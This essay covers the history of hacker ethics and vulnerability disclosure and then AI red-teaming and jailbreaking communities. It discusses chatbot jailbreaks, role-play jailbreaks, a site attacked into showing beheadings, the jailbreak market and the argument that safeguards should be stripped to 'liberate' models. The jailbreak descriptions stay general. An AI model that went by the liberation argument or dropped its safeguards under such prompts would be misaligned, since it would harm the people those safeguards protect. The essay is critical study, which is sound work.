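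The shaming's part in this is harder to judge. The story that Microsoft stonewalled its critics comes from Goerzen and Coleman's interviewees. The dotcom boom and fear of the year 2000 bug were also bringing money into security, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 made governments more interested in it. Goerzen and Coleman accept all this, but argue that hackers could take advantage of the demand only because they had already made themselves credible. That seems plausible, since an employer hiring quickly still has to decide whom to trust, but we can't check what would have happened without Bugtraq.

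### What the hats sort by

Under the usual definitions, white hats act with permission, grey hats act without permission but mean no harm, and black hats act with criminal or harmful intent. These definitions use permission to separate white from grey and intent to separate grey from black, so a tester who uses a signed contract to steal customer records counts as both white and black.

Others use a single test to assign hat colours, but they disagree on which test. Bambauer and Day, in *The Hacker's Aegis*, trace the colours to film Westerns and sort hackers mainly by motive. They describe black hats as people who look for bugs "for financial gain or malicious reasons". Taken literally, that description would include everyone who collects a bug bounty. Goerzen and Coleman use the colours to express how willing someone is to work inside or outside the law.

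A hacker's employer can also affect how they are labeled. The University of Fribourg's archive page *anti sec* preserves a description of a 2001 campaign in which black hats declared war on white hats who had gone to work for security firms. Companies also have reasons to choose a flattering word. Bugcrowd, which sells access to paid security testers, reserves "hackers" for the "good guys" in *Inside the Mind of a Hacker 2026* (2026) and treats "white hat hackers" and "security researchers" as synonyms.

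Suppose a man who tests networks for a security firm spends an evening at home exploring a dentist's server without permission. He discovers that a thief has already broken in, closes the hole and rings the dentist in the morning. He isn't a white hat if the test is permission. Judged by motive, he looks like one because he meant no harm, though he went in only out of curiosity and couldn't have known that anyone needed help. The black hats of 2001 would have called him a white hat because of his day job. If he then bills the dentist, Bambauer and Day's wording starts to make him a black hat, even though he did the same things to the server.

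These labels don't help the dentist much. She needs to know which patients' records he opened, what he changed and whether he plans to come back.

It is also hard to describe a person's whole career with one label. Coleman and Goerzen, in *Anti-security*, write that many of today's security professionals learned their skills by breaking into telephone and computer systems illegally, though usually without malice. Townsend, in *Hacker Conversations*, attributes some of the confusion to hackers' ability to change hats. The labels work better for single acts, but they caught on partly because they were a reassuring way to describe people. In a description of the talk *Security by Spectacle* (Berkman Klein Center, 2021), Coleman lists popularising the term "gray hat" among the ways a small group of hackers won legitimacy. The term suited people who published attack tools against a company's wishes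 and also wanted a senator to listen to them.

### Good, bad and former hackers

After hiring these hackers, the industry had to decide which others to admit. For *50 shades of hacking*, Tanczer (2020) interviewed IT and cybersecurity industry experts as part of a three-and-a-half-year research project on the hacker community. She examined which identities, practices and behaviour they accepted in a hacker, and how they used these to separate members of their field from outsiders. She describes the boundary as most blurred where "hacker" overlaps with "security researcher".

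Tanczer proposes picturing hackers' moral standing as a Möbius strip, a band of paper with a half-twist before the ends join. An ant walking along it reaches what looked like the other side without crossing an edge. Similarly, a hacker may move from intrusion into paid testing while doing much the same work, and may later move back. Because her interviewees came from the industry, the study is better evidence of how insiders judge hackers than of how hackers judge themselves.

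Hiring former intruders is awkward for employers. Ranum (2000), the technology chief of a security company, complained in his column *the network police blotter* that many security professionals had started as black hats and then "gone legit". He had once believed that they wanted to make up for what they had done, but by 2000 he thought most had realised they could earn a great deal of money for doing roughly what they did before.

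Ranum proposed a code of ethics under which security practitioners would renounce past crimes, never distribute attack tools and never teach people to break into systems. L0pht would have failed it because of L0phtCrack. The code allowed firms to employ former offenders who kept strictly to its rules, but Ranum said in a footnote that his own company didn't hire them. In another footnote he admitted, a little embarrassed, that as a student in 1984 he had written a program to hide himself on a university computer so he could play a forbidden game.

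The best reply to Ranum is that attackers' skills are useful to defenders and that people do change, although an employer can't easily tell who has. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Rehabilitating black hats*, Michael Calce, a convicted former hacker, says his notoriety helped with marketing. He says he still had to earn credibility, starting with smaller companies, because banks worry about who tests their systems. For *Hacker journeys*, Machande, Joinson and Smith (2025) interviewed seven former hackers about how they got into and out of illegal hacking. Their accounts can show how some people made the change, but seven interviews are too few to show how often it lasts.

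### The Anti-Security movement

Some underground hackers thought the professionals had betrayed them. Goerzen and Coleman, in *Hacking Security*, place the Anti-Security movement in the early 2000s, while the Fribourg archive dates its start to 1998 or 1999. The movement's members held that only a few skilled people should know about exploits. An unsigned draft policy on the Anti Security website, online by 2001, told hackers not to publish the bugs they found and never to pass on an exploit that someone else had trusted them with. Under the policy, anyone serious about security could report bugs to the vendor, but to nobody else.

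The policy's author claimed that most people who posted heavily to Bugtraq wanted fame and jobs, whatever they said about security. In his example, a hacker warns the vendor, waits five days and then publishes the bug with an exploit. Few administrators install the fix in time, and thousands of "script kiddies", beginners who use other people's tools, break into hundreds of thousands of machines. In a message that RandallM (2009) quoted on the Full Disclosure mailing list, a later group more bluntly accused white hats of profiting from disclosure and frightening people into buying firewalls and antivirus software.

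Part of this charge holds up. People who profit from insecurity have a reason to exaggerate it, and perhaps to add to it. The hacker who wanted to claim his achievements under his own name said he was building a career. Ranum, who despised black hats, made a similar complaint from inside the industry: some engineers at security companies spent their free time writing the attack tools that their employers sold products to stop.

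A jobseeker's report can lead to a repair just as a selfless one can, so the motive doesn't show whether publishing did harm. The movement's alternative was also weak, even by its own standards. In the first outcome the policy describes, a hacker tells neither the public nor the vendor, and the bug survives for years while he and a few trusted friends know how to use it. The author hoped this would cause little or no damage, yet conceded that exploits leaked far too often. Someone else may find the same bug, and then users have no warning. The author wrote that hackers look for bugs because "we love it", which may explain why they search but doesn't justify keeping the bugs among a few friends.

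In 2000, McClure and Scambray replied to critics of publishing vulnerabilities that society should hold script kiddies responsible, as it does other criminals (quoted in the University of Fribourg's *vulnerability disclosure debate*). That puts the blame in the right place, but it offers little reassurance to an administrator whose machines have already been broken into and who may never learn who did it.

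Some members of the movement turned from argument to attack, and encouraged others to hack white hats under the name Project Mayhem. According to Goerzen and Coleman, they succeeded so often that professionals began to treat getting hacked as a rite of passage. In July 2009, a group using the Anti-sec name apparently replaced pictures on the image-hosting site ImageShack with its manifesto. *Orwell double think and anti sec* (2009), a post on the security company blog WeLiveSecurity, joked that full disclosure, like most things, was apparently all the security industry's fault. The attack got attention, but it presumably affected mostly people who had never published an exploit.

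### Whether professional status tamed the critics

Goerzen and Coleman are critical of what happened next, writing that many hackers "lost their oppositional edge" when they entered the industry. A company that hires a security researcher usually wants her to find technical flaws in its products, and seldom pays her to ask whether the products harm people when they work as designed. In 2016, for example, the news organisation ProPublica showed that advertisers could use Facebook's targeting tools to keep housing advertisements from certain groups of people, without breaking into anything.

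Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook who had worked at @stake early in his career, made a related point at a conference of security academics in August 2019. He showed them a triangle whose small tip was information security, the field to which they had all devoted their careers. The wide base was "abuse", his word for causing harm by using a product in a technically correct way, and he thought it accounted for most of the human suffering.

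A defender of the professionals could reply that Stamos remained critical, although he was no longer at Facebook when he gave the talk. A stronger reply is that the hackers of the 1990s had wanted companies to admit flaws and fix them, and by the 2000s vendors and hackers were writing disclosure policies together. Taking a job at Microsoft after winning that argument doesn't look much like surrender. Goerzen and Coleman would answer that the hackers had won only a narrow argument, because a secure product can still serve a government that wants to watch its opponents.

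Other hackers stayed outside the profession and took up those questions. Citizen Lab's founder, who started it at the University of Toronto in 2001, was partly inspired by the Cult of the Dead Cow. The lab used security testing methods to help civil society and investigated companies that sold hacking tools to governments.

It is also unclear how much wider the critique was before companies began hiring hackers. The report *Wearing Many Hats* suggests that other communities seriously addressed surveillance and the targeting of activists only later. A blogger at Shostack + Friends Blog, who was present for much of this history, disagrees in a post of the same name that otherwise praises the report. He recalls that the cypherpunks, who promoted encryption as a protection against governments, were working on both problems in the mid-1990s, and that many of them were also hackers. If he is right,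 the companies that hired from this scene were interested in only some of its concerns.

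## AI red-teaming and jailbreaking as communities

In 2019, Stamos complained that security professionals neglected the abuse of products that worked as designed. From late 2022, companies that released chatbots found such abuse hard to ignore, because any user could try to make a chatbot produce something vile. The people who tested the chatbots came from security teams, universities, content moderation and social media. They had different ideas of what they were doing, but "AI red-teaming" became the name for nearly all of it.

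### Four activities that share a name

Suppose a travel company puts a chatbot on its website to handle bookings. A security tester tries to make it reveal another customer's passport number or cancel a stranger's flight. She is looking for ordinary vulnerabilities, and the company can judge her findings much as it would judge a security flaw in its payment page.

A colleague tests the same chatbot for harmful content. He poses as a drunk customer, then as a desperate one, and notes whether it insults him or gives him dangerous advice. Gillespie and colleagues compare this work with content moderation on social media, where the concerns are very similar: hate speech, harassment, self-harm, and misinformation. The work doesn't require a security background. In an early project at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, researchers asked several hundred untrained crowdworkers to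 "make the AI behave badly".

The developer of the underlying model may also want to know whether it could help someone build a weapon. Testing for such dangerous capabilities requires experts such as chemists, who can tell a correct answer from a wrong one stated confidently. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it sought help from more than 50 outside experts, though most had backgrounds in cybersecurity or in trust and safety, the field that deals with misuse of online services. Capability testers want to find out what a model can do, so they may not need a jailbreak if the developer gives them a version without safeguards.

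An example of public jailbreaking is a customer with spare time who gets an airline's booking chatbot to write a limerick about lost luggage and posts a screenshot. Nobody hired him, and his reward is making strangers laugh. The limerick might hurt the airline, but it hurts nobody else.

The four overlap. The trick behind the limerick might also expose passport numbers, which would make it relevant to the security tester. But a company can do one kind of testing, skip the rest, and still truthfully claim that it has red-teamed its chatbot. Gillespie and colleagues point out that AI developers use red-teaming to show the public that they are responsible, and that governments have relied on it too. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since rescinded, told developers of the riskiest models to share the results of all their red-team safety tests, but even a developer that had tested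 only for insults would have had results to share.

### What testers think they inherit from hackers

Google describes its AI red team as "ethical hackers", which Gillespie and colleagues take as a reference to white-hat hackers. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who tested generative AI or worked closely with those who did. Two worked for firms that other companies hire to test their systems, and they saw themselves as stand-ins for malicious hackers, much as a penetration tester would. Testers inside technology companies saw a weaker connection to hacking and talked more about evaluation. One said he wasn't there just to attack or steal information, and he found the work meaningful because he was testing how systems and users reacted. A risk expert compared AI red-teamers to content moderators, and a university researcher called them security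 guards.

Contractors sell attacks, so it suits them to think like attackers. In-house testers have to get on with the people who built the product, and several worked on defence as well as attack. One contractor said his team had generated entertaining fake reports of a weather disaster. Managers at first thought the reports might attract people to the product, but later they were furious and ordered the team to stop. "They want the blue team [the defenders] to win," he said. Security testers usually assume that a successful attack helps the defender, but these managers didn't want that help.

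Some of these testers also had a narrow view of their task. At a large social media platform, each of four team members watched for a different set of keywords, and they discussed nothing beyond their lists. When Ren and colleagues asked testers whom they were trying to protect, they gave vague answers that included teenagers, gullible people, and "only consumers". Most of the interviewees were in their twenties, and more than half had done this work for less than a year. The study covered a young workforce in one country, and testers elsewhere may see their job differently.

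A sharper complaint is that AI testers have inherited the wrong part of the tradition. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that red-teaming began as an exercise in critical thinking and that AI developers have narrowed it to finding flaws in finished models. They want a mixed team, including lawyers, ethicists and managers, to start work before the system is built and continue until it is retired, rather than have testers collect clever "gotcha" failures. The team would first ask whether the problem needs AI at all. At the travel company, it might ask why a chatbot should be able to cancel flights, a question jailbreaking can't answer.

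Majumdar and colleagues would keep much from cybersecurity, mostly its routines. Testers should record each finding, rank it by risk, make sure someone fixes it and check that the fix hasn't caused a new problem. They also think that teams could automate much of what is now called AI red-teaming. This is good advice for a company, but it leaves little room for outsiders, who can't attend the meeting where the company decides what to build. It also stretches the term "red-teaming", which hardly implies an adversary any more if it covers a legal department's review of a business plan.

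They write that true red-teaming needs "an alchemist mindset", a phrase from jailbreakers. They take the idea from an early study of people who attacked chatbots when the activity still had no agreed name.

### The first people to jailbreak ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within hours people were posting screenshots of it breaking its rules. Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 of them that December and January for *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023). They began with the people most active in online discussions and asked each one to suggest others. The interviewees, mostly men, included a penetration tester, an artist, a game designer, several professors and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Some worked for Microsoft or Google. Models and their safeguards have changed a great deal since then, so the study is best read as a history of how the community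 started.

Inie and colleagues asked participants what they called the activity instead of naming it themselves. Six people said prompt engineering, four red teaming, four prompt injection, three gaming, three hacking, two jailbreaking and two exploitation. People often used more than one name, and there were at least eighteen others, from "input testing" to "spellcasting". One participant answered with a picture called *Promptmancer*, in which a figure with a face like a black skull smokes a cigarette and seems to move shapes on a wall without touching them. Another said that prompt engineering means getting a model to do what you want, while red-teaming means getting it to do something you want and its creators don't.

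Most of them attacked models in their own time because they enjoyed it, much as Peter Samson enjoyed writing his Roman numeral program at MIT. One man said he would wonder whether a model would do a certain thing and then lose an hour or two in a trance of trial and error. Another participant said, "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" A third wanted a fight between Tom Bombadil, the singing woodsman in *The Lord of the Rings*, and the Marvel character Drax. He never got the fight, but the model wrote a scene he liked better, in which the two sat in the woods and discussed their inner feelings.

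Many also had a more serious motive. They worried about what companies would do with these models if nobody broke them in public. One man didn't want Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, or anyone else to think that Altman had powerful AI under control. He wanted people to see that the safeguards would fail as soon as a clever opponent tried to break them. L0pht had published Windows weaknesses for a similar reason.

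They disagreed about which failures mattered. The man who worried about Altman didn't care if a chatbot said racist things. Another participant thought offensive language mattered commercially, for example in customer support, but doubted it mattered much otherwise. A third asked who would see the output. He saw no great problem with a chatbot being rude in private to the person who provoked it, but he objected to people tricking a social media bot into insulting strangers.

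Money and reputation also motivated some participants. A few tested models for a living, and one admitted he wanted to be hired to do it. Another had asked ChatGPT to rewrite the rap song "Baby Got Back" in the style of *The Canterbury Tales*, and about 100,000 people saw the result.

One participant estimated that the active group on Twitter had perhaps a dozen people, who picked up one another's ideas and played with them like actors improvising a scene. They published their prompts, mostly as screenshots, and expected others to copy and change them, as MIT's programmers had done with their programs. They were also careful about credit. A man who had collected many jailbreaks in a blog post worried that the interviewers thought he had invented them, so he told them that most came from other people and that the post credited them.

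Professional red-teamers learned from amateurs. The professionals had a private Slack group open to red-teamers from different employers, but one of them said that after trying an academic framework, his team went "back to square one" and did what people on Twitter had been doing for months. Developers also read the public posts and kept changing their models, so a prompt that worked one day might fail the next. Few people seem to have objected to this publishing. Only one participant remembered any criticism, from someone who thought his writing was making jailbreaking more popular.

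From these interviews, Inie and colleagues built a five-part definition of red-teaming for large language models. The activity is limit-seeking, because people look for the boundary that a model's creators have set and try to cross it. Participants most often compared the model to a fortress. The activity is also non-malicious, and it is manual, meaning that a person writes the prompts. Other researchers had already automated such attacks, but the manual kind was new in that people could now attack a computer system in plain English without knowing anything about computing. One participant had his friends and family try it as a game.

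AI red-teaming is a team effort even among strangers, because each person builds on what others have posted. It also takes an alchemist mindset, a willingness to mix things together without knowing why some of them work. Several participants talked about magic, and one described a custom of calling prompts spells and models demons. He thought the silliness was useful because it reminded people how little they understood and stopped them from believing their own hype.

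### How "non-malicious" got into the definition

An interviewer could roughly check four of the five parts by watching people work or reading what they posted. The fifth, "non-malicious", rests on what participants said about themselves. Inie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody was likely to tell them about a crime. They had also found their participants through open discussions on social media, and a fraudster with a working jailbreak has good reason to keep quiet about it. One of the three researchers who analysed the interviews had been an interviewee himself. The other two brought him in for his knowledge of the wider debate, which no doubt helped, but it gave a member of the community a say in how the study described the community.

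Inie and colleagues also write that people can jailbreak a model with good or bad intentions, but that red-teaming is "inherently non-malicious". Only four of their 28 participants had called the activity red teaming. The researchers chose that name, partly because everyone they had met seemed harmless. If they had met a malicious jailbreaker, they could have said that he wasn't red-teaming, so no interview could have contradicted this part of the definition. It is a sensible rule for using the word, since a military red team works for the side it attacks, but it isn't evidence of how many jailbreakers mean well.

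Good intentions don't rule out harm either. One participant was shown a website that generated illustrated stories for children. He saw that it was open to attack and explained how. He meant no harm and didn't try the attack himself, but others did, and the site started producing pictures of people being beheaded, which any child using it might have seen.

### How many ordinary users have tried it

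By mid-2024, many people outside this circle had tried to get round a chatbot's refusal. In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) screened a nearly representative sample of 3,270 UK adults in June and July 2024. Just over a third used a chatbot at least once a week. Grosse and Ebert gave these regular users the main survey and had 906 respondents left after removing hasty and careless answers.

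People may jailbreak a chatbot without knowing the word, so the survey questions covered the subject in steps. The first was whether a chatbot had ever refused to do something, and 351 of the 834 people whose answers Grosse and Ebert report said that one had. The next was whether they had tried to make it produce what it had refused, and 231 had, about half of them more than once. Those 231 people are roughly two thirds of those who had met a refusal, 27.7% of the 834, and 25.5% of all 906 regular users. Grosse and Ebert describe the overall share as both a fourth and "nearly a third", but about a quarter is the safer figure.

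Of the 906 people, 14.2% gave exploring the chatbot's limits as a motive, 13.4% entertainment and 13.2% looking for specific information. These percentages are low because most of the 906 had never tried jailbreaking. Among the 231 who had, slightly more than half gave each motive, since they could choose several. Grosse and Ebert also report that 191 people had a single motive. That can't be right, because 65 others named two and 38 named all three, which would make 294 people, more than the 231 who had tried.

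Curiosity and fun were therefore common well beyond the people Inie and colleagues had met. The survey is less informative about bad intentions because it offered only three motives, none of them harmful, and one of these, "specific information", could mean almost anything. The question was also broad enough to include people who had only reworded an innocent request. One respondent said the chatbot had misunderstood him and that he "was doing nothing wrong". Another had run into trouble over a gory scene in a book they were writing.

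Grosse and Ebert wonder whether "exploring a new technology" would describe most of this better than "jailbreaking". They add that harmless curiosity can still cause trouble at work, for example if an employee experiments with a chatbot that has access to payroll. Most of the 231 probably belonged to no community. A person who argues with a chatbot at home and then forgets about it doesn't need rules about sharing and credit.

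### Pliny the Liberator, BASI and BT6

Other people have made jailbreaking a cause. The best known, who calls himself Pliny the Liberator, publishes universal jailbreaks, which get past the safeguards of many models. The podcast Latent Space interviewed him and his collaborator John V in *Jailbreaking AGI*, which it presents as Pliny's first major interview, and disguised both men's voices. Both became known in the field while keeping their handles, unlike the hackers who gave theirs up for careers in security.

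John V helped found BASI, a Discord community of about 40,000 members, according to Latent Space. BT6, a much smaller group, vetted its 28 "operators" for skill and integrity and admitted them in two intakes. Vetting for integrity departs from the norm among Levy's programmers, who claimed to judge people by their hacking alone. BT6 also commits itself to "radical transparency" and to releasing its work as open source. Latent Space calls BT6 a white-hat collective. The label seems to refer to the members' intentions rather than to authorization, since a developer is unlikely to have given anyone permission to publish a universal jailbreak.

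Pliny describes his mission as liberation. He and John V regard safeguards as restraints that make models less capable without making anyone safer, and Latent Space describes their refusal to "lobotomize models". They mainly argue that locking down a model is futile because models that anyone can download and modify are close behind, and that real security comes from the system around the model and real safety from measures in the physical world.

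Security professionals would recognize the second argument. David C gave developers much the same advice about prompt injection. The travel company would do better to make its chatbot unable to cancel strangers' flights than to train it to refuse such requests.

The first argument is weaker. If open models really are close behind, a safeguard may delay misuse by only a year or so, but that delay could matter a good deal for chemical weapons. Latent Space also credits Pliny with predicting, eleven months ahead, a way of using a jailbroken Claude in real attacks that Anthropic later disclosed. If so, he understands attackers well. But the attacks also suggest that a jailbroken model can do real damage, which is the reason companies give for having safeguards.

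### The dispute over Anthropic's data

Pliny's best-known quarrel was with Anthropic. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes filters that check what users type and what the model produces. The company hoped they would make it safer to offer models capable of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It tested a prototype by inviting independent jailbreakers to attack it. MSPowerUser's *You won't easily jailbreak Anthropic's Claude AI models anymore* cites company figures that 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying over two months. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak.

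In February 2025 Anthropic opened a public demonstration in which participants tried to pass eight levels about chemical weapons with a single jailbreak. VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks* reported soon after the launch that nobody had yet succeeded by Anthropic's definition. But a bug in the interface had let some people, including Pliny, advance through the levels without jailbreaking anything.

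Pliny and John V complained about the interface, errors in the judging and what they saw as changing criteria for success. They also wanted Anthropic to publish the data from the challenge. When the company offered a bounty, which Latent Space reports was $30,000, Pliny did not take part. The pair refuse to do work whose data they can't make public.

They have a reasonable case. Thousands of attempts to break a safeguard are useful to anyone who studies safeguards, and the participants did much of the work. If the data stays with Anthropic, other developers and university researchers can't learn from it. Some participants may also dislike helping to build a filter they oppose. The people Inie and colleagues interviewed in 2022 shared their jailbreaks and put names to them, and a closed competition prevents both.

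Anthropic has reasons for caution too. VentureBeat reported that universal jailbreaks worry the company because they could let non-experts carry out complex scientific work they otherwise couldn't. A full record of a challenge about chemical weapons would show which approaches came closest to working, and it might contain some of the answers the filters are meant to block. The company could remove those answers before publishing the record, or delay publication until its defences had changed. Either option would satisfy many researchers, though perhaps not people who insist on complete openness.

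A later programme, announced in Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), was more closed. The company invited experienced red-teamers to apply and said it was limiting entry so that it could respond to submissions promptly. This is a fair reason to have fewer participants, but it doesn't affect whether they may publish their data.

In 2026, when people had lost access to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, the programmer Simon Willison quoted a report on what might satisfy the US administration. One option was for Anthropic to prevent all jailbreaks of its models, although the report said this may be impossible. If officials expect this, a published jailbreak can do a company far more harm than embarrassment, which gives the company a stronger reason to keep its test data private.

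### The trade in jailbreaks

IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares* reports on work by Open Measures, which tracks attackers across online platforms. Ryan Aliapoulios, who wrote the Open Measures study, says that jailbreaking used to be "a niche community interest" but now has a division of labour, in which people discover jailbreaks on 4chan, develop them together on Discord and sell them on Telegram. He also thinks that X helps newcomers find these platforms, but calls that a subjective interpretation.

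This is good reason to believe that a market exists. It is much weaker evidence of the market's size, because IT Brew gives no figures for sales, buyers or victims. Activity on Discord also doesn't show that anyone is committing a crime. As IT Brew notes, breaking a company's rules for using its model can be safe and legal, which is one reason criminals are hard to pick out. The article doesn't mention BASI or BT6.

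People who publish jailbreaks for fun may be as harmless as the participants in the 2022 interviews, but they have no say in who uses their prompts next. A seller can take a prompt that someone posted with a joke and a friend's name on it, remove the name and charge for it. The Cult of the Dead Cow was in much the same position after it released Back Orifice in the 1990s. But that group knew it was releasing an attack tool, while a jailbreaker may think he is posting a funny screenshot.

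### Liberation or coercive control

In the preprint *Blind Compliance*, Ackles and Whitson (2026) attack the ideal of liberation. They begin with the older meaning of jailbreaking, in which someone removes the manufacturer's restrictions from an iPhone and gains full use of what the device could already do. Many jailbreaks of language models instead have the model play a character who will comply. Ackles and Whitson argue that such a jailbreak doesn't uncover a truer model. They draw on work by Murray Shanahan and colleagues, who describe language models as role-players with no true self to reveal. On this view, the jailbreak only replaces one character with another, who exists to obey the user.

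This is a strong objection to the claim that the jailbreaker has freed the model. He could reply that he has freed the user, who can now get what they want from a product without asking the company. That would put him closer to Stallman, who cared about what people could do with their software, but he would have to give up most of the talk about liberating AI.

Their second argument draws on coercive control, the term the sociologist Evan Stark used for the way some abusers dominate a partner through a lasting pattern of threats, surveillance, isolation and rules. Ackles and Whitson sort Stark's examples into categories and separate those that require a body, such as physical violence, from those that don't. They then read one popular jailbreak for Claude line by line and find several that don't require a body, including threats of abandonment and affection used as a means of control. They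 conclude that the jailbreak re-enacts the dynamics of sexualised coercive control.

They don't accuse jailbreakers of abusive intentions or argue that the model suffers or is conscious. They warn that a close reading of one text can't support conclusions about every kind of jailbreak. Both say they have been targets of prolonged coercive control, and that this helps them recognise its patterns.

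If nobody suffers, it is hard to say what is wrong with the re-enactment. A playwright can write an abuser's lines, and an actor can speak them every night, without coercing anyone. Ackles and Whitson could answer that a jailbreaker, unlike an actor, is giving orders to something that responds, not performing for an audience. To make this a moral objection, they would still need to show that the practice harms someone, perhaps the user or people he later deals with. They ask whether models should give people a limitless space for violent impulses, but they offer no evidence about how it affects them.

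Their practical point depends less on the comparison. Developers train models partly on human ratings, which trains them to produce responses people approve of. Ackles and Whitson think this kind of jailbreak works because that training succeeded, so making a model even more responsive to its users won't protect it.

The jailbreak in the study circulates on a Reddit forum with about 37,000 visitors a week and only 148 contributions. Most visitors evidently come to read or to take what they need. The customs of sharing and credit that developed in 2022 suited a small group in which everyone posted, and they place few obligations on people who never post.

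The critique also applies to professionals. If the wrong lies in how a person treats the model, an Anthropic employee who enters the same text to test a filter is doing the same thing as a hobbyist. Gillespie and colleagues identify the tester herself as a possible victim. They quote a red-teamer who suggested a motto for the trade: "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work." They worry that people who spend their days thinking like a harasser or a trafficker may suffer moral injury, the distress that comes from acting against one's own moral code. There is little research so far on whether AI red-teamers do. Unlike a hobbyist, an employee who begins to feel uneasy may not be able to stop.

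## When and to whom a flaw should be disclosed

Full disclosure means publishing all the details of a vulnerability even if no fix exists, as a jailbreaker does when he posts a working prompt before the model's developer has seen it. Non-disclosure means telling nobody, or only a few trusted people, as the Anti-Security movement recommended. Coordinated disclosure means telling the vendor first and publishing after a fix or an agreed deadline. The security researcher who told the student to write privately to her university and give it time was recommending this.

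Many companies call this "responsible disclosure", which implies that anyone who publishes sooner is irresponsible, whatever their reasons. "Coordinated disclosure" is more neutral, but people mean different things by it. Google Project Zero (2019), a team at Google that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, uses the term for arrangements where the vendor always sets the publication date. Much of the dispute is about who sets that date.

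### The case for telling everyone at once

Suppose a security researcher discovers that a popular baby monitor lets any stranger who sends the right request see its pictures. She could publish all the details immediately, arguing that attackers may already know about the flaw, that parents can protect themselves once they know too, and that the manufacturer won't act until someone embarrasses it.

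Attackers sometimes do know about a flaw before it is disclosed. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that examines a decade of vulnerability records, cites a finding that attacks using undisclosed flaws lasted 312 days on average before disclosure. That average covers only flaws that attackers were using, so it doesn't show how often criminals already have a flaw that a researcher discovers, while publication certainly gives it to them. The preprint also cites an estimate that other people rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held vulnerabilities each year. At that rate, the chance that somebody else would find the baby monitor flaw during a 90-day wait is about 1.4%. If the researcher published tonight, most attackers would probably be learning of the flaw for the first time.

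The argument about self-protection suits the baby monitor because a parent can unplug it, but a hospital can't unplug its patient records. Users also have to hear the warning and act on it, and they are often slow to act even when a fix exists. According to Lbath and colleagues, a patch for software on company computers can take more than six months to reach 90% of the machines.

A researcher could publish a warning but withhold the details. In July, Willis (2025) announced that Project Zero would try this. Within about a week of reporting a vulnerability, the team would name the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the date the details would come out. That might be enough for a nervous parent to unplug a baby monitor. Project Zero had earlier argued that such notices hardly help attackers, because all complex software has vulnerabilities. But for the same reason, users don't learn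 much from them either.

The claim about embarrassment has more support. L0pht made a similar point to the Senate in 1998, and Google Project Zero reports that its researchers let vendors set the disclosure date for over a decade, during which many fixes took more than six months and some flaws were never fixed. Even so, a manufacturer may work just as hard if it knows the details will be published in three months as it would if they were published immediately. The researcher can then apply pressure without putting users at immediate risk, provided the manufacturer believes she will publish at the deadline.

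### How deadlines became the compromise

In 2000 a hacker called Rain Forest Puppy wrote RFPolicy, which set terms for disclosure between researchers and vendors. A vendor had five working days to reply to a report. If it replied, kept the researcher informed and gave good reasons for needing more time to fix the flaw, the researcher was supposed to wait. If it stayed silent, the researcher could publish, so the policy mainly penalised vendors that ignored reports. The vendor was also supposed to credit the researcher when it released the fix.

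Two international standards later described the vendor's side of the exchange. ISO/IEC 29147 covers how a vendor receives reports and publishes advisories, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers how it investigates and fixes flaws internally. Vendors now had a routine to follow, but the people involved still had to decide when to publish.

Project Zero set a deadline of 90 days after its report and applied it to every vendor. From 2021 it added a month for users to install the patch. In the examples in Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, the details of a flaw patched on day 47 came out on day 77, and those of a flaw patched on day 83 came out on day 113. If there was no patch by day 90, the team published anyway, unless the vendor could finish one within a 14-day grace period. For flaws that attackers were already using, the vendor had seven days instead of 90.

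A fixed deadline saves both sides from bargaining over every bug, but it can force disclosure before a patch is ready. In 2015 Google published a vulnerability before Microsoft could patch it, and Microsoft accused Google of wanting a "gotcha", according to Tech Brew's *Anthropic loosens the lid on Mythos*. Google Project Zero describes a similar case in which a vendor's monthly update was due two days after the deadline, and says such cases led to the grace period. By July 2025 Google had extended the deadline beyond its usual rules in only 10 of 2,103 cases. One was for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in processor chips, which took 216 days.

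Google Project Zero argues that publishing an unfixed flaw makes little difference to attackers in the short term. Its reports usually describe one link in a chain of several exploits, and anyone skilled enough to supply the other links could find a different flaw to use. That is plausible for an attack on a modern phone, but it wouldn't excuse publishing the baby monitor flaw, because a description of that weakness is nearly the whole attack. The team concedes that some attackers wait for this kind of easily used bug.

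The Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerabilities from researchers and passes them to vendors, generally gave vendors 120 days before disclosing a flaw. TechTarget's *Zero Day Initiative launches new bug disclosure timelines* (2022) reports that it shortened this to between 30 and 90 days for flaws that a vendor had already tried and failed to repair, because it wanted to stop paying twice for the same bug.

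### Whether disclosure speeds up repairs

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, published by Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang in 2010, is the best-known test of the argument that disclosure pressures vendors to release patches. They combined records from CERT and SecurityFocus, which by then ran Bugtraq, and compared how soon vendors released patches before and after a vulnerability became public. Disclosure raised the chance that a vendor would release a patch at any given moment by nearly two and a half times. Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws, and open-source projects responded faster than closed-source vendors.

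This is good evidence that publicity hurries vendors, but nobody chose at random which flaws to publish, and the ones that became public early may have differed from the rest in ways the records don't show. The study also measured vendors' speed, not the number of people attacked in the meantime.

Project Zero's own figures also suggest that vendors respond to deadlines. By its count, vendors fixed 95.5% of the flaws it reported before the details were published. One vendor became 40% faster over seven years, and another began releasing security updates twice as often. The team has an interest in its policy looking successful, and vendors may have been improving anyway. The timing of repairs is stronger evidence. Of the 1,927 flaws the team reported after the grace period began in February 2015, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days. They fixed 238 of the remaining 298 within the next 14 days.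 Repairs would be unlikely to cluster this way if vendors were ignoring the deadlines.

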